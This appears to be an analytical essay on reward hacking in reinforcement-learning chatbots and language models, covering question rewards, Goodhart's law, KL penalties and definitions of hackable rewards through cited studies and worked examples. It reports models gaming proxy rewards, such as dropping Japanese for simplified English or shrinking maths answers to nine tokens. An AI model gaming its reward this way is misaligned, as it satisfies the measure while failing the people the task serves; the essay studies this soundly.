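Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 on the readability formula.

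In the 2019 chatbot reward, the number of words the user typed probably varied more than the question term. But much of that variation came from the users, so it added noise to the updates without consistently favouring any kind of reply. The question term varied only because of what the bot wrote. A reward is most likely to dominate training if it is large and depends reliably on what the agent does.

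In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of reliability using a policy that could do nothing useful, take a shortcut, or make a real attempt at the task. In one example, the shortcut always earns an easy reward and earns the main reward 10 per cent of the time. The real attempt earns the main reward 91 per cent of the time and the easy one 10 per cent. The shortcut is therefore worth 1.10 on average and the real attempt 1.01.

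At the start, the real attempt was nine times as common as the shortcut. Training first made the real attempt even more common, but then the shortcut took over completely. The shortcut provably takes over from any starting point if the sum treats the two rewards equally and the shortcut earns its reward more reliably. The proof covers the average update, without sampling noise. We would expect the action with the higher total to win in the end, but the theorem also shows that a head start doesn't protect the better behaviour.

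Experiments with language models had similar results. In one, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters received equal rewards for answering maths problems correctly and for keeping its answers under 200 tokens. Its answers shrank to 9 tokens on average, too short for any working. It solved 14 per cent of the problems within four attempts, compared with 48 per cent for a model rewarded only for correctness.

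Reducing the weight of the easy reward mostly delayed the problem. In another test, the model earned the easy reward by giving a negative number as its final answer, although only about 5 per cent of the correct answers were negative. At every weight tested from 0.1 to 0.5, the same model ended up giving negative answers almost every time. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, avoided this at a weight of 0.1 and kept nearly all of its accuracy.

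A small weight gives little protection because of how GRPO rescales rewards. Suppose a problem is so hard that none of eight sampled answers is correct, but four of them are negative. At a weight of 0.1, the negative answers earn 0.1 and the others earn nothing. The average and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same at a weight of 1, so the weight has no effect on the hardest problems.

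As a remedy, Ichihara and colleagues standardise each reward separately before adding them. This worked for translation, where the Llama model's accuracy was 0.66 and its readability 0.69, both slightly better than before training. But when Li, Woo and colleagues tried the same method on their maths problems, the answers still shrank to 9 tokens. This is probably because standardising corrects for differences in the size of the rewards but not in how reliably the model can earn them. It is easier for the model to keep every answer under 200 tokens than to get every answer right.

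An agent can game its reward without intending to cheat. The policy in the proof consists of three numbers, and the two-choice bot above consists of one. Neither could represent a user, a designer or a rule, yet both learn behaviour that people describe as exploiting the reward. Larger networks could represent such things, but gaming a reward is not in itself evidence that they do.

### How one phrase crowds out the others

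So far, "asking a question" has been a single action, but a real bot can choose among thousands of questions. The question reward gives most of them the same score, so it doesn't explain why a bot would settle on just one.

Part of the explanation is that common phrases improve faster. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived how the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs, *i* and *j*, changes during training:

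$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

An output's advantage, *a*, is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Suppose a bot asks one stock question 20 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time. Each earns a reward of 1, and everything else the bot says earns nothing. The average reward is 0.3, so both questions have an advantage of 0.7. Multiplying that by each question's probability gives an update of 0.14 for the first and 0.07 for the second, so the gap between them widens.

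Training can even reinforce a common phrase faster than a better one. Suppose a stock question has a probability of 0.3 and earns 1, while a good follow-up question has a probability of 0.01 and earns 2. The updates are 0.204 and 0.017, so the stock question gains about twelve times as fast. With exact averages and unlimited time, the bot would still settle on the follow-up, because it earns more. But a real bot learns only from the replies it samples. If the probability of the follow-up falls to one in a million, it will probably not appear in a training run of 100,000 replies. And since the actual question reward is the same for both, the follow-up would have no advantage even if the bot sampled it.

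Sinha and colleagues overstate this collapse slightly when they call it inevitable. In their equation, the gap between two equally rewarded questions widens only while the bot still gives some replies that earn less. Once every reply earns the full reward, both advantages are zero and only random sampling can change the gap. They did see the collapse in an experiment on a grid with four equally good regions, where GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an added bonus for variety. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, the policy covered all four.

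Another cause is the baseline, a number many algorithms subtract from the reward before each update. With no baseline, any question that earns any reward becomes more likely just because the bot tried it. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this "committal" behaviour and reports that policies with a low baseline quickly settled on one action, sometimes a bad one. Saleh and colleagues subtracted the average reward, which should weaken this effect, but their REINFORCE bot still settled on a single question.

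A stock question also earns the reward in every conversation. Schaul and colleagues studied a policy that was partly shared between two situations, each with a different correct action. Learning the correct action for one situation interfered with learning the other, and the cosine between the two gradients was −0.5. If the same action is correct in both situations, their formula gives +0.5. A policy that performs equally well in both situations therefore learns three times as fast when they share a correct action as when they don't. Under the question reward, "What do you do for fun?" is a correct action in every conversation, whereas a good follow-up question suits only one.

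Researchers see a similar loss of variety in current language models. They measure it with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and low when it nearly always chooses the same one. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy usually collapses during training on tasks with checkable answers, and that tokens with above-average rewards are the main cause. According to *STARE* (2026), a model's sampled answers to a prompt then become so similar that training can make little further progress. Sampling more randomly only delays this.

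Less variety can sometimes help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that several studies found benefits from lower entropy. That makes sense for a maths problem, where a model can concentrate on a method that works, but in small talk, giving the same reply on every turn is a failure even if it was good the first time.

In 2020 Jaques and colleagues noticed that all their reinforcement-learning dialogue bots repeated themselves more than the language model they started from, including those penalised for drifting away from human text. They hypothesised that the small dataset had led the bots to concentrate on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards, but they didn't test this.

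### Learning by the word or by the reply

With plain REINFORCE, Saleh and colleagues credited a reply's reward to its individual words. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so the update multiplies every word's gradient by the same return. If "what do you do for fun?" earns the question reward, the update also makes "do", "for" and "fun" more probable in their positions, although only "what" and the question mark earned the reward.

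This lets the bot learn a fixed sentence quickly. The sentence has seven tokens, counting the question mark. If each has a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.5⁷, or less than 1 per cent. If training raises each token's probability to 0.9, the sentence's probability rises to 48 per cent, and at 0.99 it rises to 93 per cent. Each success makes all seven tokens more likely, so the bot tends to repeat the exact wording that worked before.

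The return for a reply also includes the discounted rewards from later turns, so if a bot opens with a remark and then asks two questions, the remark gets some credit for both. The algorithm can correct this only by averaging over many conversations. A bot that asks the same question on every turn largely avoids the problem, because each reply earns its own reward.

VHRL also gives credit to the plan for the reply, the vector *z* that the network draws before writing. This vector comes from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the conversation so far. Training minimises a loss that covers both the plan and the words:

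$$\mathcal{L} = -\left(\alpha R^m \ln p_\theta(z \mid s) + \beta R^w \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid z, s)\right)$$

The first term adjusts the plan and the second adjusts the words. The team used the same rewards for both returns, *Rᵐ* and *Rʷ*, though the two could come from different rewards. The constants α and β set how strongly each level learns.

The same vector can produce replies with different wording. When a question earns a reward, the first term moves the distribution towards similar vectors, which may produce questions with different words. This could explain why the VHRL bot learned to ask questions in general while the REINFORCE bot learned one question. But VHRL also contains the word-level term, so it could learn a fixed sentence if β were large compared with α. The paper doesn't give either value.

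In the published learning curves for the other four rewards, REINFORCE did worse than VHRL on repetition and similarity, and about as well on toxicity and sentiment. Saleh and colleagues believe this is because toxicity and sentiment depend mostly on word choice, while repetition and similarity are properties of whole replies. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, for example by varying α and β while keeping everything else the same.

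One of their other experiments suggests that the utterance level isn't enough by itself. They trained a version that alternated between the two levels and prevented word-level learning from changing the part of the network that plans the reply. Users rated it below the full method. But that comparison used all five rewards together, so it is weak evidence about questions in particular.

### A practice partner that cannot leave

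Each of these bots practised with a fixed copy of itself, which couldn't get bored, lose patience or walk away. So the bot couldn't learn from it how a real person would react to the tenth identical question.

A more realistic partner might have made less difference than expected. The question reward doesn't depend on what the partner says, so a bored partner could lower it only by leaving. If users left after two turns instead of three, a bot that asks a question every turn would lose a third of its undiscounted reward. But the human testers chatted longer with this bot than with any other in the comparison, so they might not have discouraged it either. A live partner protects against gaming only if the reward depends on the partner's reaction or if people leave when the bot annoys them.

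### Learning from old conversations

Jaques and colleagues trained Batch Q on logged conversations, and it came to ask empty questions for a different reason. In Q-learning, the bot chooses the word with the highest estimated value, rather than gradually becoming more likely to give replies it has tried. Even a tiny difference between two estimates can therefore decide what it says every time, and the overestimated words tend to be rare in the log.

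Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how serious such extrapolation error can be, using a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In one experiment, two agents learned with the same algorithm from the same data as it was collected, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent that learned offline from a million steps of a trained expert's data soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value.

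The problem also occurs outside robotics. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested offline methods on Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions, as a chatbot chooses from a vocabulary. The existing methods did worse than the policy that had collected the data.

Errors can also build up, because each estimate uses the estimate for the next step. Suppose that taking the maximum adds 0.4 at every step, as in the earlier example of 20,000 equally good words. With a discount factor γ, the total bias settles at 0.4γ/(1 − γ). This is about 40 for γ = 0.99, a common choice in games, and 0.4 for the γ = 0.5 that Jaques and colleagues used. Their heavy discounting probably limited the bias, but 0.4 is still more than twice the 0.157 that the bot could earn from a question.

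Learning from live practice therefore tends to strengthen phrases the bot already uses often, while offline Q-learning tends to favour phrases that rarely appear in the data. That would explain why the REINFORCE bot stayed fluent and the Batch Q bot did not.

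## When does more of the rewarded behaviour stop meaning a better result?

The question reward is the same for every reply that contains a question, however many questions came before it. To test whether that makes sense, researchers need bots that differ in how often they ask questions and in little else. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See et al. (2019) built such bots without using a reward. They trained a recurrent network on human small talk and gave it an extra input, a number from 0 to 10. Of the training replies labelled 7, for example, 70 per cent contained a question mark. The network learned to match the proportion for each number, but could still place its questions where they fitted.

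The team tested 28 configurations, each with over 100 crowdworkers, who chatted for six turns and then rated the bot from 1 to 4. Six of the configurations varied the question setting:

| Replies with a question | Engagingness | Listening | Humanness | Word pairs repeated from earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.84 | 3.10 | 2.46 | 0.06% |
| 17.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 | 2.46 | 0.09% |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.24 | 2.40 | 0.40% |
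| 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 2.35 | 0.80% |
| 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.94 | 2.35 | 1.27% |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 | 2.19 | 7.64% |

Engagingness peaked when the bot asked questions in 65.7 per cent of its replies. The team's baseline bot asked them in 50.0 per cent of its replies, and the people in the training conversations in only 28.8 per cent. This bot's best rate may have been so high because its statements were dull. If so, a better bot should ask less. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to use the human rate as a target in a reward.

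The curve is shallow. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the rise of 0.15 from the lowest rate to the peak could easily be due to chance. The fall of 0.25 after the peak is more likely to be real. Reducing repetition raised the bot's engagingness from 2.29 to 2.82, an increase about twice the range of the question curve.

Repetition also complicates the last row. The bots had a penalty for reusing word pairs, and questions need pairs such as "do you" and "what is". At setting 10 the penalty cut the question rate from 97.7 to 79.7 per cent, and the team had to relax it to reach 99.5. Some of the drop in engagingness may therefore come from repeated phrases. (This also suggests that Saleh and colleagues weakened a useful counterweight when they exempted question words from their repetition penalty.)

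Only 11.9 per cent of raters said that the bot that asked questions almost every time asked about them too much, so a designer who waited for complaints might not notice a problem. See and colleagues caution that the task invites questions, because it tells two strangers to get to know each other. They expect people to tolerate constant questions less in ordinary conversation.

The team also tried a cruder method, which raised the probability of question words and question marks as the bot wrote. At high strength it produced replies such as "What???????" and "Who? When? How?", which would both earn the full 2019 question reward. At negative strength it suppressed harmless sentences like "I'm learning how to knit", which would earn 0.5 under the same reward.

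### A reward that never levels off

If every question includes a question word, a bot that asks questions in a fraction q of its replies earns 0.157q per reply from the 2019 question term. Because this reward is linear in q, training pushes the rate up just as hard at 90 per cent as at 20 per cent, although the table suggests that more questions help, if at all, only up to about 66 per cent. For good listening, which the designers wanted questions to stand for, the best rate is lower still, at about 49 per cent.

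This pattern is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain it geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction. Training can move the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side. The policy then has to move along that side, which may lead away from the goal.

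Suppose a bot can ask a question, which is worth 1 to the user, respond to what the user has just said, which is worth 1.2, or produce filler, which is worth nothing. It starts with 30 per cent questions, 50 per cent responses and 20 per cent filler, so its average turn is worth 0.90. The most direct way to raise the share of questions is to take equally from responses and filler. Each new question then replaces half a response, worth 0.6, and half a turn of filler, worth nothing, so the user gains 0.4.

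At 70 per cent questions, there is no filler left to replace, and the average turn is worth 1.06. Each further question replaces a whole response and loses the user 0.2, so the average falls to 1.00 when the bot asks every time. The question reward rises throughout, from 0.3 to 0.7 to 1.

An imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to such a fall. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small artificial environments, using pairs of randomly generated rewards as the goal and the proxy. The true reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. We can't use that figure to estimate how often a question reward fails, because people don't design rewards at random.

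*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant has the wrong value everywhere but still ranks every output correctly. It lists four possible curves for the true reward: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise then a fall, and a fall then a rise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the curve has at most one turning point when a system samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The proof doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but the engagingness scores in the table also have a single peak.

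### Reaching the reward without passing through the goal

Questions seemed like a good measure of attention because, among people, attentive listeners tend to ask them. Attention causes the questions, so making a bot produce more questions doesn't make it more attentive.

A well-known classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises, distinguishes four ways in which a proxy can fail:

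- In the regressional kind, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the difference between proxy and goal.
- In the extremal kind, the relationship changes at extreme values.
- In the causal kind, the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal.
- In the adversarial kind, someone deliberately games the measure.

The reward for asking questions has at least the causal and extremal faults. People asked a question in 28.8 per cent of their replies, so ordinary conversations contain little evidence about what happens when one side asks a question in every reply.

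*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about length. If informative answers are both longer and better, a reward model could learn to reward length. Choosing answers by their score would then produce longer answers that are no better.

Sometimes the proxy does affect the goal, but finding out takes an experiment. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) discusses whether an employer who rewards punctuality gets more productive workers. Being on time may help people work, or productive people may just happen to be punctual. The paper proves that anyone who successfully rewards improvement rather than gaming must have solved a causal problem of this kind.

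See and colleagues set the question rate themselves, whereas the studies of speed daters and good listeners mostly compared people who chose how much to ask. When See and colleagues changed little or nothing besides the rate, the benefit was small at best. That fits the idea that much of a question's value lies in the attention behind it, which the 0-to-10 rate setting doesn't control.

### The cost of faking

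A causal shortcut matters more when it takes little effort. The standard economic treatment of this problem in pay schemes is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between several activities and does more of each until the burden of a little more effort equals the extra pay. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a state test to get a better performance rating.

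Suppose a worker earns 1 for each point on some measure and can gain points by real work or by faking. The marginal cost of real work equals the amount already done, and the marginal cost of faking is a tenth of the amount already faked. The worker continues each until its marginal cost equals the pay, which gives 1 unit of real work and 10 of faking, so only 9 per cent of the score is genuine. Doubling the pay raises these to 2 and 20, which leaves the genuine share unchanged. To raise that share to half, the employer has to make faking as costly as real work.

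This example is generous, because faking doesn't take time away from the real work. Holmstrom and Milgrom were mainly interested in activities that compete. If the employer can measure activity 1 perfectly and activity 2 not at all, and the worker does some of both, their formula for the best pay rate reduces to

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more of each activity. The fraction, which comes from the curvature of the worker's costs, is how much of activity 2 the worker gives up for each extra unit of activity 1. The right reward for a measurable activity is therefore its value minus the value of whatever it displaces.

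For the three-way bot, this gives 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 while questions still replace some filler, and 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 once they replace only responses, so a fixed positive weight can't be right in both situations.

Sometimes it is better not to reward a behaviour at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not their courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, and the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to use the starting language model without training it on a reward. That would have been better in the 2020 study, where users rated the starting model well above Batch Q.

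Some behaviours are harder for a chatbot than others, even though a policy doesn't get tired or dislike work. A behaviour is harder if it uses up more of a limited reply, or if the network needs more training before it can produce the behaviour reliably. Asking "What?" takes little space and little training. A good follow-up question is harder because the network has to pick out something in the user's message worth asking about.

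Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model directly to AI training. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation misses at least one, and that the agent divides a limited budget of effort between them. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the agent follows the evaluation as opposed to the designer's real goal. For a dimension with true weight w and reward weight r, they define a distortion index

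$$D = \lambda\,\frac{r}{w} + (1-\lambda)$$

An unmeasured dimension has r = 0, so its index takes the lowest possible value, 1 − λ. Suppose questions and attentiveness matter equally, with w = 1 for each, but the reward covers only questions, with r = 3. At λ = 0.5, the index is 2 for questions and 0.5 for attentiveness. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 94 per cent of its effort into questions and 6 per cent into attentiveness, instead of half into each.

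Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation, but they prove only that the agent does worse than it would with an ideal division of effort. It may still do better than it did before training. They also claim that any measured dimension with an index above 1 gets too much effort, which isn't true in general. If three equally important dimensions have indices of 1.1, 5 and 0.5, the one at 1.1 gets about 5 per cent of the effort when it should get a third, because the one at 5 gets nearly all of it.

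### When are two rewards "unhackable"?

Could a designer find a proxy that is simpler than the real goal and still completely safe? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this question precise. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

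$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Otherwise they are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may ignore some differences, but it must never reverse one.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

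Whether a reward is hackable depends heavily on which policies are in the set. If we take See and colleagues' scores at face value, the question reward is unhackable for the four bots with question rates from 2 to 66 per cent, because their engagingness never falls as the rate rises. Adding the bot that asked questions 99.5 per cent of the time makes the reward hackable. If the goal is listening instead of engagingness, the reward is hackable even for the original four, because the bot at 66 per cent scored lower on listening than the one at 49 per cent.

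For larger sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true goal does, provided neither gives every policy the same score. The result applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy together with every slight variation on it. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help, because those sets contain open sets too.

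This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Two such sums agree about every small change only if their weight vectors point in the same direction. The bot with three kinds of turn could switch 10 per cent of its turns from responses to questions, which would raise its question reward by 0.1 but lower the value to the user by 0.02. It could make this change from the start, even though the most direct route for training increases the value to the user at first.

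With a finite set of policies, however, every goal has some proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem also requires that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. Along a line, every reward of this kind is constant, rises steadily or falls steadily, so any two rewards that aren't constant rank the policies in either the same order or the reverse order. This correction is minor. A bigger limitation for designers is that the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, so the one they have written may still be hackable.

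None of this predicts what a training run will do. The negative theorem proves that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but training might never move from the better policy to the worse. The theorem also counts reversals of any size, including harmless ones. A policy with a low proxy score and excellent results makes the proxy and the true reward a hackable pair, even though training on the proxy would rarely find that policy. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards by hand in nine settings and saw hacking in five. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability also doesn't determine whether the resulting policy does good or harm.

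### Definitions based on correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) objected that a definition under which nearly every proxy is hackable is too strict to be useful. Their own definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base policy does.

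A simulation of self-driving cars joining a motorway illustrates this. In normal traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But cars trained to increase average speed blocked the slip roads. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely, while the cars stuck on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

By this definition the bot with three kinds of turn doesn't hack its reward. It ends at 1.00, which is below its peak of 1.06 but above its starting value of 0.90. If each turn counts separately and a yes-or-no reward has a positive correlation, the rewarded turns are better than average, so a bot that produces only those turns must improve, provided they stay as good as they were.

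Real question bots don't meet the proviso. Batch Q's questions were far worse than those in human conversation, and a question that repeats the previous one loses most of its value. A designer can't detect either problem from a correlation measured in old conversations. Batch Q also ended up well below its starting model, as the definition of hacking requires. It is less clear whether the question term on its own was ever a proxy in this sense, because the 2020 appendix doesn't list it among the bot rewards that correlated with users' votes.

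*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes three cases by what happens to the goal at the highest proxy scores. In the benign case, the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated at those scores, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, raising the proxy score further no longer helps with the goal. In the strong case, it drives the goal to its minimum.

The question reward is at least weakly affected, because it has a ceiling. Once every reply earns the full 1, an attentive interviewer and a bot that repeats "what do you do for fun?" get the same reward.

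### Doesn't every reward depend on what the agent does?

One objection to singling out self-triggered rewards is that every reward training can raise depends on the agent's actions. A joke that makes the user laugh is as much the bot's own output as a question mark is. The theorem about unhackable rewards also applies to rewards for laughter, so it may seem that self-triggering can't be what matters.

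The objection is right that rewards commonly depend on the agent's actions, but they differ in what has to happen between the action and the reward. A laughter reward arrives only after somebody has read the reply and reacted, and that person's experience is part of what the designers care about. The bot gets a question reward as soon as it writes a question, so the user's reaction can't change the reward when questions are no longer welcome.

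A user's reaction is only a partial safeguard, since a bot may find ways to get the reaction without giving the user a good conversation. A reward can also be sound without involving a user. In the maths experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues, the model could trigger the rewards for correct answers and for short ones itself, but only the reward for short answers did damage. A model can keep an answer short without doing any mathematics, but it can't reliably get the answer right that way.

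## Does keeping the chatbot close to human language prevent the gaming?

In the 2019 study, Jaques and colleagues also trained bots with a penalty for drifting away from the prior model, the language model from which training started. They measured the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_\tau q(\tau) \ln \frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}$$

Here τ is a sequence of words, q(τ) is the probability that the bot writes it, and p(τ) is the probability that the prior model would. The divergence is zero if the two models agree, and large if the bot often writes things that the prior model would rarely write. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the bot always gives the same reply, and the prior model would give that reply 1 per cent of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

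The penalised bot maximises its expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the divergence:

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r(\tau)]}{c} - D_{KL}[q \,\|\, p]$$

One nat of divergence cancels out c units of reward, so a larger c means a stronger penalty. The team used c = 2. Most later work, including the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead multiplies the divergence by a weight β, but the best policy is the same if β = c.

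To find that policy, we can put both terms into one sum:

$$L(q) = -\sum_\tau q(\tau) \ln \frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/c}} = \ln Z - D_{KL}[q \,\|\, q^*]$$

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/c}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/c}$$

Z doesn't depend on the bot's policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so L is highest when q equals q\*. The best policy takes each reply's prior probability, multiplies it by e^(r/c), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.)

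Suppose the prior model asks a question in 30 per cent of its replies, and a reply gets a reward of 1 if it asks a question and 0 otherwise. With c = 2, the multiplier for questions is e^0.5, or 1.65, so their new share is 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.7), or about 41 per cent. With c = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the bot asks a question in all but about one of every 9,400 replies.

In the full 2019 reward, where a question added only 0.157, the same formula gives 32 per cent. By this formula, c = 2 is a strong penalty. But the appendix describes c as the weight on the reward, which makes this less certain. If the code multiplied the reward by 2 instead of dividing it by 2, a bot trained on questions alone would ask in 76 per cent of its replies. The example also treats a reply as a single choice and ignores the discount factor.

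### Which exploits are cheap?

A bot that asks a question in every reply gains 0.7 in reward but diverges from the prior model by −ln 0.3, or about 1.2 nats per reply. At c = 2 the penalty for this divergence is 2.4, so always asking scores worse than leaving the prior model unchanged. At c = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.12, which is less than the gain in reward.

The penalty for broken English is much larger. Thirty words that each have a prior probability of one in a thousand add 207 nats, which makes the penalty far too large for the exploit to be worthwhile, even at c = 0.1. The penalty is good at preventing exploits that rarely appear in human text, but weak against those that appear often, such as asking questions.

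The formula also multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded replies by the same number, so their relative frequencies stay as they were in the prior model. In theory, a bot trained with the penalty wouldn't settle on one stock question, but it also wouldn't learn to prefer thoughtful questions to empty ones.

Real training can depart from this. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) showed as much in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. Their automatic checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. At the theoretical optimum, the wrong answers' share of all accepted answers would have stayed at about 0.128. When each problem had its own acceptable wrong answer, training reduced the share to 0.025. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share averaged 0.160 across ten runs, ranging from 0.02 to 0.56. At three times the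 learning rate, the share rose by 0.60. A stock question is like the shared wrong answer because it earns the reward in every conversation.

The penalty adds up word by word, so the way to earn a reward with the smallest penalty may be to change only a few words. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes this argument about maths training that rewards an answer for agreeing with the majority of sampled answers. A model can keep its reasoning close to the prior and change only the final answer. A chatbot could similarly write a normal reply and add "what about you?" at the end.

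A habit can also draw a smaller penalty once it has started. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded, while the untrained model played the student. An ordinary KL penalty worked poorly because the reward outweighed a weak one and a strong one kept the teacher from learning anything. So the team gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

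With a budget of 20 nats for diverging from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the original model would probably have stayed silent too. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time, but a language model acting as judge still preferred the untrained teacher in 85 per cent of comparisons.

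The penalty for asking questions could shrink in the same way. Ten questions in a row incur a penalty of 12 nats if each has a prior probability of 30 per cent, but only 4.3 nats if that probability rises to 90 per cent after the first three.

### How did people rate the penalised bots?

Jaques and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty, one that kept the maximum from ordinary Q-learning and one that replaced it with a softer kind of average.

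| Bot | 2019: total | 2019: fluency | 2019: diversity | 2020: total | 2020: fluency | 2020: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior model, no reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 4.34 | 4.66 | 16.03 | 3.83 | 4.05 |
| Batch Q, no penalty | 11.91 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 8.70 | 2.85 | 1.15 |
| KL penalty, ordinary maximum | 13.98 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 12.18 | 2.88 | 2.65 |
| KL penalty, soft average | 14.67 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 11.30 | 2.73 | 2.30 |

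The penalty helped. The best penalised bot recovered 41 per cent of the points Batch Q had lost in the 2019 study, and 47 per cent in the 2020 study. But in both studies people still preferred the prior model, which had not been trained on the reward. The 2019 paper mentions this only in a footnote, and attributes it to the rewards not covering everything that makes a conversation good. The prior model's 2019 score first appears in the appendix to the 2020 paper by Jaques and colleagues.

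A stronger penalty would probably have raised the ratings, since a bot with an infinite penalty is the prior model. The papers report results only for c = 2, so we don't know whether any strength would have beaten the prior model.

We can't tell from the ratings how much of the improvement came from less gaming, because the penalty also reduces extrapolation error. Each word's estimated value now includes the logarithm of its prior probability. A word with a prior probability of one in 100,000 therefore loses 11.5 points, so an overestimate of 0.4 no longer matters. The soft average reduces the error further by weighting each next word by its prior probability. In the earlier example of 20,000 equally good words, this cuts the average overestimate from 0.4 to at most 0.005.

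With a penalty for unusual language, better fluency accounted for half of the best bot's gain in 2019, but in 2020 fluency hardly changed, and the largest gain was in diversity. I would have expected the penalty to improve fluency most.

### Bots trained on the question reward alone

Both studies also trained bots on one reward at a time, always with the KL penalty and the soft average. The question bot scored 14.71 in 2019, second of eight, and 14.05 in 2020, sixth of eight. In 2019 it did about as well as the bot trained on all seven rewards by the same method (14.67), and in 2020 it did better than the bot trained on all eight (11.30).

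The penalty didn't stop the 2019 question bot from collecting its reward. Jaques and colleagues report that the bot was "easily able to exploit this reward", although they don't say what share of its replies contained a question. Its fluency score was 4.31, close to the prior model's 4.34, but its diversity score was 3.31, compared with 4.66. It seems to have asked many well-formed questions, which people found somewhat monotonous.

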